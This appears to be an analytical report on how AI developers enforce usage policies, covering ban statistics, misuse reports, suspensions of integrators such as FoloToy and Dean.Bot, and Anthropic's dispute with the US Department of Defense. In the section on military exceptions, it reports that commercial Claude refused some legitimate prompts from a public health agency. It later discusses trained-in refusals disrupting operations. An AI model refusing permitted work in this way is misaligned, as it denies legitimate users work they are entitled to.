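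Restraint is easier to study at universities because they often publish their reasons. Mount Royal University, in Canada, advises that an AI detector's score cannot support punishment, and the first reason it gives is that "the vendor itself disclaims this use". This is unusually direct evidence that a limitation statement influenced an institution. The university's advice is stricter than that of the vendor, Turnitin, which objected only to relying on the score alone. But the university had other objections, including the risk to particular groups of students, so it might have reached the same conclusion without Turnitin's warning.

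Other universities restricted the tool for reasons that overlap with Turnitin's advice. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* concludes that detection software is not effective and that detection will get harder as AI improves. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* advises staff to use the detector only on passages of at least 300 words, because it is more accurate on longer texts. Melbourne kept the tool but narrowed its use, which is what a good limitation statement should achieve.

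At the start, in 2023, about 98% of client institutions had the detector enabled. Some of them may still have heeded the warning, because a university could enable the tool and forbid staff to punish anyone based on its score.

In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images as well as text from people living in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. Durner quotes the clause in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Hugging Face also blocked EU users from downloading the models from Meta's pages. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4, as IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reports.

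The block presumably stopped some European projects, but it is unknown how many companies gave up rather than finding a copy elsewhere. In a discussion titled *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, one programmer thought Meta would probably not sue a researcher who used the models anyway. The exclusion is also weak evidence about the effect of warnings, because it is a licence term backed by a technical barrier and is unrelated to where the models make mistakes.

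The clause also did not stop Europeans from using the models, because it exempts the end users of products that contain them. A hospital in Paris could use an American company's product built on a Llama model, even though the hospital's own programmers had no licence to run that model.

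## How often do developers enforce their policies, and against whom?

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can cut off a company that breaks a binding use policy, whereas a hospital or university that ignores a limitation statement usually keeps the model. Anthropic alone now closes millions of accounts every six months. However, most cases that developers publish involve criminals, spies and propagandists, and outsiders appear to have uncovered the best-known violations by companies that had built products with the models.

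### From detection to appeal

Since OpenAI stopped approving applications in advance, it has had to find violations after launch. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reprint a detailed account of its methods from the system card for GPT-4. Anthropic describes a similar process, which has four steps:

1. **Detection.** Programs called classifiers scan for content that might break the rules. OpenAI also investigates unusual traffic through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic combines automated detection with reports from users, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).
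2. **Human review.** OpenAI's reviewers check whether the classifiers are blocking the right content and study how people use the models. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates serious cases.
3. **Action.** When a user repeatedly submits prohibited requests, OpenAI may issue a warning, suspend the account or, in severe cases, ban the user.
4. **Appeal.** A user whom Anthropic has banned can log in to the closed account and fill out a form, as Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains. Staff can then look into the ban again.

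OpenAI's reviewers check how well the software works, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every ban.

Violations are easiest to detect when someone has already identified the prohibited material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse or exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from software that compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images. This kind of matching cannot show whether a qualified person reviewed an insurance decision.

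### What a developer can see

A developer's view depends on how people reach the model. In the example of the insurer's chatbot, there are three possibilities:

| How the customer reaches the model | What the developer can observe | Whom it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app | The conversation and the customer's account | The customer |
| Through a chatbot that calls the developer's API | Requests from the software company's account | The software company |
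| Through a chatbot running an open-weight model on the software company's machines | Nothing | Nobody |

Developers can learn a lot from their own apps. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret.

When an integrator sits between the developer and the insurer, the developer may still be able to scan the text of the requests, but it doesn't necessarily know who wrote them or what the insurer did with the answers. IBM and Writer, two companies that sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what purposes. These two companies scored highest in the index, so a general reluctance to disclose doesn't explain the missing information.

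Developers can also misidentify who is responsible for misuse through an API account. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who stole the API keys of organisations they had hacked. A key works like a password for a company's software, so requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

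Cutting off an integrator also affects many people who have done nothing wrong. If Anthropic closed the software company's account because the insurer had let the chatbot refuse claims without review, the chatbot would stop working for every customer, including other insurers that used it properly. A warning may therefore be more sensible than a ban, but outsiders seldom hear about warnings.

When an open-weight model runs on machines the developer doesn't control, the developer can learn about a violation only from other people, and its licence may be unenforceable.

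### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The series begins with the second half of 2024, when the company banned 1.1 million accounts (Anthropic, 2025). The last two columns of this table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
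| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 5.1% | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The rates are approximate because some people may appeal in one period against a ban from the period before.

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. It banned about 63,000 a day, so software presumably makes most of the decisions. The proportion of people who appealed hardly changed, but the proportion of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This could be because Anthropic banned more people by mistake or because its staff became more willing to reverse bans, and the totals don't show which.

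#### How many bans were mistakes?

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.37% of the number it imposed. This is probably close to a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, since some wrongly banned people will not have appealed and may instead have opened another account or switched to a competitor.

If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans (10.6% of 11.4 million) would be mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The true number is very uncertain, and Anthropic would need to re-examine a random sample of bans to narrow it down.

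#### How many violations did Anthropic miss?

The most important missing number is how many violators went undetected. Without it, the detection rate (the share of violators who are caught) can't be calculated, even though the number caught is roughly known. Anthropic's published total for the first half of 2026 is 11.4 million accounts, which would be nearly all violators if 12 million accounts broke the rules, but only a tenth if 114 million did.

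The size of the user base would at least show what share of accounts Anthropic bans. But Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their index published detailed usage statistics for its main model.

A rise in the total number of bans could mean that Anthropic got better at catching violators, that more people broke the rules, or that the company had more users. One operator can also open many accounts, so a few large networks could account for many of the bans.

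#### Which rules did people break?

The total also mixes very different violations. In August, Anthropic (2025) described its bans only as enforcement of the usage policy. By the following January, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total could therefore include both an account banned for fraud and one banned because someone used Claude for harmless homework in an unsupported country. If Anthropic changed what it counts when it changed the wording, the earlier and later totals are not directly comparable.

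Anthropic also does not separate individual users from companies that build products with its models, so its figures do not show how many companies it banned, if any. Most of the 11.4 million banned accounts were presumably individual or fake, since there are unlikely to be that many such companies. But a few hundred company bans could matter more for this question than millions of individual bans, because each could remove a product that thousands of people use.

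### Whom the misuse reports describe

Developers give more detail in their reports on misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the report Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse so far.

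None of the seven areas covers a company that runs an ordinary medical or insurance product without the human review that Anthropic requires. Anthropic may still enforce the requirement, since it says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and a warning to a hospital software company would probably not qualify. But an integrator that wanted to know how seriously Anthropic takes the rule would find no example there.

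Some of the offenders did build products. The report includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scam from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency used both an automated chatbot and people typing requests into ChatGPT. These products were themselves fraudulent, so adding safeguards could hardly have made them comply with a use policy. The policy gave the developer grounds to end the offenders' access, but it was unlikely to change their plans.

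OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can contain any number of accounts, so this figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's count of millions of accounts. It also does not cover OpenAI's routine automated bans.

#### Who noticed

Developers found many of these violations themselves. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it credits automated safeguards and its own investigators with finding them. Other investigations start with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating another Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, which could presumably see messages to victims that never passed through ChatGPT.

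A tip like this helps because the developer sees the text its model writes, while someone else sees what happens to it. Integrators create the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI share information on threats with other companies and with authorities, which should help them find criminals. There is no sign of a similar channel for hospitals or patients to report that a product lacks human review, although Anthropic accepts reports from users of its own services.

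#### Whether bans last

Bans do not always stop the people they target. OpenAI's full October 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only a fragment that looks harmless.

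An offender who loses one account may still lose time and money. A legitimate company may lose much more, because it has a reputation, customers and a product that depends on the model. The threat of a ban could therefore most strongly deter the companies that appear least often in the reports, provided they believe the developer might notice a violation.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic's figures are incomplete, but many developers publish less. In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 types of information. Five of these concerned use policies: who may use the model, which uses are allowed, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region.

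| Points out of five for use policies | Companies |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anthropic |
| 4 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| 3 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| 2 | Meta |

All 13 companies earned the points for describing permitted users and uses, so Meta must have earned none for explaining how or how often it enforces its policy. The six companies with three points each had only one point left for enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences, so none of them could have disclosed both how and how often it enforced its rules. Google must have earned a point for disclosing at least one of the two.

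OpenAI had begun to disclose less about how it enforces its policies. In 2024, the index credited it for describing its classifiers, reviewers, warnings and bans. In 2025, Wan and colleagues assessed o3 and found a much less detailed description, which mentioned that the model could refuse to create an image if a request might break the rules.

This was a decline in disclosure, and OpenAI's enforcement may not have changed. The company published its misuse reports throughout the period. The scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into answering the researchers. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic did not submit one but still got full marks on use policies because its figures were already public.

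A developer can also score well while enforcing very little. If it reported zero bans, it would get credit for openness. It would deserve that credit, because an integrator could then judge how likely the developer was to act.

### A teddy bear and a political chatbot

In two cases, OpenAI cut off companies that had built products on its models. In both, the violation became public through the work of someone other than OpenAI.

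#### FoloToy

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of four AI toys. Kumma, an AI-powered teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy, had discussed sexual topics in detail and explained where to find dangerous household objects. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* dates the group's report to 13 November. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that by the next day OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy.

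OpenAI based the suspension on its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18. A spokesperson confirmed the suspension to NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). The company also said that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. OpenAI's monitoring may have flagged the bear earlier, but there is no public evidence that the company acted before the consumer group did.

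Model developers have difficulty monitoring toys because they may not know that the user is a child. A conversation that would be acceptable between an adult and a general chatbot can break the rules when a child has it with a teddy bear. The consumer group could see the toy, its packaging and its intended customers, while OpenAI saw mainly text through its API. OpenAI could have learned this by asking FoloToy what it was building.

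FoloToy stopped selling the bear, announced a safety audit and resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. By then OpenAI's suspension also seemed to be over. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore reports that customers could choose two of OpenAI's newest models on the toy's web portal. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access.

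The episode led FoloToy to change the product. The company said it had strengthened its filters, and it moved away from GPT-4o, the older model that had produced some of the worst answers. This counts as constraint by the standard set out at the start, because FoloToy added safeguards that it probably would not have added that month otherwise. But the bad publicity alone might have had the same effect, and the policy had not stopped FoloToy from launching the bear.

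OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy could address only part of the problem. Landymore reports that the company's bear gave its advice on finding dangerous objects while running a model that customers could select instead of OpenAI's, made by the French developer Mistral. Even if FoloToy had lost access to OpenAI permanently, it could have kept selling the bear with Mistral's model. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the consumer group's report, called the removal of one product a good step "but far from a systemic fix" in the group's statement on the suspension, quoted by CNN.

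#### Dean.Bot

In January 2024 OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman running against President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A super PAC, which may raise unlimited funds but must operate independently of the candidate, had paid for the bot. Voters could talk to it in real time on the website Dean.Bot. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) describes the ban as OpenAI's first known action against the use of its models in a political campaign.

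The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips. This reduced the risk of deception, but the bot still violated OpenAI's policy, which prohibited all political campaigning. The rule was easy enough to apply that an outsider could have spotted the violation immediately on opening the website.

Even so, OpenAI and Delphi disagreed about whether Delphi had understood the rule. OpenAI said that the developer was "knowingly violating" its policies. Delphi's co-founder told The Washington Post that the company had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed the bot, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*. His account implies that a clear rule failed because Delphi misread the terms or didn't read them, while OpenAI's implies that Delphi had read the rule and gambled that nobody would enforce it.

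Press coverage seems to have prompted OpenAI to ban the developer of the Dean Phillips bot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reports that the ban was a response to a Washington Post story about the super PAC behind the bot. One of the group's founders had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the story would have been hard to ignore. In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, also after press reports.

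The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. This case shows how a customer might respond to a ban by switching models. The ban still delayed the group just before the New Hampshire primary, and a few weeks' delay can be as damaging to a campaign tool as a permanent ban.

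Two cases are too few to estimate how often developers act against integrators. OpenAI also had a strong reason to respond quickly in both, because journalists were already writing about the talking toy and the presidential candidate. An unsafe tool used only by a lender's staff would attract much less attention.

### Custom GPTs

Enforcement faces obstacles besides poor visibility. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can publish in OpenAI's store. OpenAI runs both the store and the models, so it has far more control over these products than over a toy that calls its API.

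*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) gathered 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 "Actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service such as a travel site. It reports that several Actions collected sensitive information such as passwords, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited this. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

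Missing disclosures were much more common than confirmed violations of OpenAI's rules, so the 5.8% is not a compliance rate. The researchers also used a language model to classify the data and compare it with privacy policies, a method that can introduce errors. But they did not need OpenAI's internal records to find the password collectors, and OpenAI could have run a similar check before listing them.

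Another study, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), examined 1,000 potentially risky GPTs and identified virtual girlfriends, copyright infringement and academic fraud as problems directly relevant to OpenAI's policies. Because the researchers selected GPTs that looked risky, their sample can't be used to estimate how common violations were across the store. Both studies date from 2024, and OpenAI may have improved its checks since then.

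Virtual girlfriends are a useful test of enforcement because their makers have to advertise them. A simple search should find a GPT that offers romance in its title, while one that secretly collects passwords might escape notice. If virtual girlfriends stay in a store, it is more likely that the developer has not prioritized removing them than that it failed to find them.

### When the penalty is too harsh

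More enforcement is not always better. In late November 2026, Google faced a backlash after it suspended a developer's Google account in a dispute linked to Antigravity, its AI coding tool. The case drew attention from Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games, and several programmers wondered whether it was safe to use Google's AI models with their main accounts. Google rewrote its terms within days (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*).

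Under the old terms, violations could lead to the suspension or termination of a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is another coding tool). Programmers worried that they could also lose their email, photos and files. Under the new terms, a violation can end a user's access to Antigravity but doesn't affect the rest of their Google account, and the user can appeal.

Google also clarified that programmers may run Antigravity from inside other coding tools. The head of Antigravity acknowledged that users had found the earlier terms confusing.

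Vague rules combined with severe penalties frighten off careful customers who might have complied. A programmer who can't tell whether a use is allowed, and could lose years of email over it, has good reason to choose another company's tool. Someone who creates a throwaway account to break the rules has much less to lose. Google's revision reduces the penalty but may improve compliance by making the rules easier to follow.

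An appeal is less helpful to a business whose product depends on the model than to a programmer, who can use another tool for a week while Google reconsiders. If a developer suspends the business by mistake, its product may stop working for all its customers until the appeal succeeds.

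## Do prohibitions hold when a powerful customer wants the prohibited use?

A start-up that loses its account with a developer usually has to change its product or find another model, but an army can offer a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, insist on different terms or punish a supplier that refuses. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each had to reconcile a written prohibition with military or intelligence work, and did so in very different ways.

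### How a contract can replace the public policy

A use policy binds customers only through a contract, so a large customer can negotiate a contract that omits the policy or substitutes a special version. The contract can also say that the negotiated terms override the policy wherever the two conflict. The developer can agree to any of this without changing the public policy. For example, if a hospital group persuaded a developer to waive human review of treatment advice, the public policy would still contain that requirement.

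Anthropic has had a special policy for the US military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the version in force in January 2026, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. That version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Someone who read only the commercial policy could not have known which of its rules applied to the military.

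Such exceptions can be sensible. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Rules written for the general public can easily obstruct experts, and a military customer may have good reasons to keep its terms confidential. But when the terms are confidential, outsiders cannot tell an exception that helps a disease researcher from one that removes an important safeguard.

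### OpenAI drops its military ban

OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase in a broader rewrite. The news site The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

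Larger defence projects followed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administrative work.

The old ban was so broad that, read literally, it could have stopped the military from using ChatGPT to summarise a supply manual, so narrowing it was defensible. The way OpenAI did it is more worrying for anyone who relies on such policies, because the company could remove the ban by itself, and the public found out only because a reporter noticed. OpenAI did not reverse the decision after it became public. No public evidence shows that a particular customer demanded the change, but the ban would have been an obstacle to the contracts OpenAI later signed.

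### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued other work for Israel.

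Microsoft had promised customers not to look at their content, so the reviewers relied on the company's business records, such as accounts and internal messages. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information that Microsoft could not access. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company admitted at the time that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

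Because customers are promised privacy, a prohibition on surveillance depends largely on whistleblowers and journalists. The promise is hard to fault, since a cloud company that read its customers' files to check for misuse would itself be conducting surveillance. The written term did not stop the unit from storing the calls, but it gave Microsoft clear grounds to act once the press had investigated. Staff protests over the company's Israeli contracts may have added to the pressure.

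Microsoft stopped providing the service, but the surveillance may well have continued elsewhere. The Guardian reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit moved the data soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense left a much fuller record, because Anthropic sued. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the military version of Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

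#### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to another military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restriction on weapons to the department on technical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic's usage policy covers uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", so this restriction was in effect an intended-use statement that the company had made binding. He gave a technical reason for the restriction on surveillance too, that Claude might collect more information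 about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Anthropic could not have enforced either restriction by technical means. It can't directly see how the department uses Claude. The government version includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The restrictions therefore depended on the department's willingness to keep its promise.

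The department nevertheless spent months trying to remove the prohibitions, which suggests that it expected to obey them. Military lawyers and contractors may refuse a use that a contract forbids, even if nobody outside would find out. The department may also have objected in principle to a supplier setting terms for the armed forces, whatever it planned to do. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, so the dispute was about permission for future uses rather than a known violation.

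#### From deadline to blacklist

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute escalated as follows in 2026:

- **9 January.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
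- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February.** Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the defence department to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company received the letter the next day.

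Agencies acted quickly. The Treasury, the health department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among those that cut off or refused access to Claude.

A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, contained the government's whole rationale. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, become hostile in the press and demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

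The last point apparently referred to Anthropic's December offer to consider exceptions to its restrictions. By Michael's account, the department would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but a military official could understandably see it as a veto.

#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One law lets the department exclude a supplier from its national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has its own procedure, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

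| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the designation under the sabotage law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and struck down the designation under the sabotage law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

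The government appealed against the March order, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the sabotage law allows. She was not convinced that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "we are very close here." In April, the government began discussing the use of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

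The evidence on Michael's main technical concern also favoured Anthropic. No one disputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The judges in Washington gave more weight to the government's judgement. In April they declined to suspend the designation and wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict.

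In September the majority of a US appeals court held that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was reasonable and rejected the claim that it was retaliatory. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

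This worry is hard to reconcile with the finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, but it does not depend entirely on remote control. A model can also refuse a request because of its training, as the disease-control agency discovered. Such a refusal would be a problem in combat, but deleting the two disputed sentences from the contract would not change what a model has learned to refuse. The department could look for such refusals in the tests that it and its cloud providers already run on each new Claude model before approving it.

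#### Where the dispute stands

Judge Lin's August ruling blocks the government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. It did not restore Anthropic's military business, because the Washington ruling covers a separate designation and the company remains excluded from military contracts under the 2018 Act. The administration was divided on the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a week after the August ruling, a senior defence official insisted that the blacklist still applied.

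Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, particularly in a dispute about military supplies.

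#### What rivals agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal message that the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just benefited from his company's exclusion, so his claim needs independent support. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

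Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. One of the reports they cite concerns a classified deal with Google. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know what the companies conceded. Even a contract that permits all lawful uses could leave the developer free to train its model to refuse some of them.

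The military found a willing supplier more easily than it could replace Claude. Toh and Mullins report that it now relies more on OpenAI but has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems, although their sources for those difficulties date from March. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Anthropic's restrictions held in the sense that the company refused to sell without them. But no public evidence shows that the department dropped or narrowed a planned use, or added safeguards, because of them. The department had enough bargaining power to replace Anthropic instead. Publicity, which had pushed Microsoft to act against its customer, may have hurt Anthropic. Michael listed Anthropic's statements in the press among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

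### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

Hegseth's January memo made the demand on Anthropic a general rule for the department's AI contracts. In its California lawsuit, Anthropic challenged the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation, but not the memo, so its victory did not give other developers a right to sell to the military on restrictive terms.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed something similar for civilian agencies in March 2026. The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have had three main effects on use restrictions:

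- The vendor would grant an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".
- The system could not refuse to produce an output because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would not have to retrain the model.
- The clause would override any conflicting policy or commercial terms, including those of a developer that had not signed the contract.

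A software company that sold an agency a chatbot built on another company's model would have had to promise that the developer's policies would not cause refusals, even if the seller had no control over those policies or the model's training. The exemption from retraining would not have helped much, because a refusal can come from training that reflects the developer's policy, and it is unclear how anyone would have separated the effects of the policy from those of the training.

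The same draft required vendors to supply system cards and information on known limitations when the government asked. GSA thus wanted to read the developers' warnings and keep the right to decide how to act on them. This position is coherent and close to how Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to use a model card.

Contractors objected strongly to the draft, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the revision dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on policy-based refusals. The government's licence would instead cover the purposes defined in each contract and the features available to commercial customers. Other provisions became stricter. Vendors would have to ensure that a model was truthful and free of ideological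 manipulation, where the first draft had required only commercial efforts, and the clause would apply to contracts across GSA rather than to one purchasing programme.

GSA has since settled on a text, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The June deletions were only a proposal, so vendors need to check the final wording. The revision still shows that many companies objecting together can win a concession from the government that Anthropic, negotiating alone with the defence department, could not. The agencies' needs also differ, since few civilian offices would regard a chatbot's refusal as a threat to lives.

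### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Michael argued that a private company cannot control the rules of the US military. Restrictions that look reasonable today could also set a precedent for a supplier with worse motives to withhold a tool in wartime for commercial or political reasons. Toh and Mullins, who criticize the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies, also regard the dispute as a reminder of how much influence Silicon Valley has over the conduct of war.

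Anthropic argues that declining to sell something is different from telling the military what to do. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At the appeals court in May, the company's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

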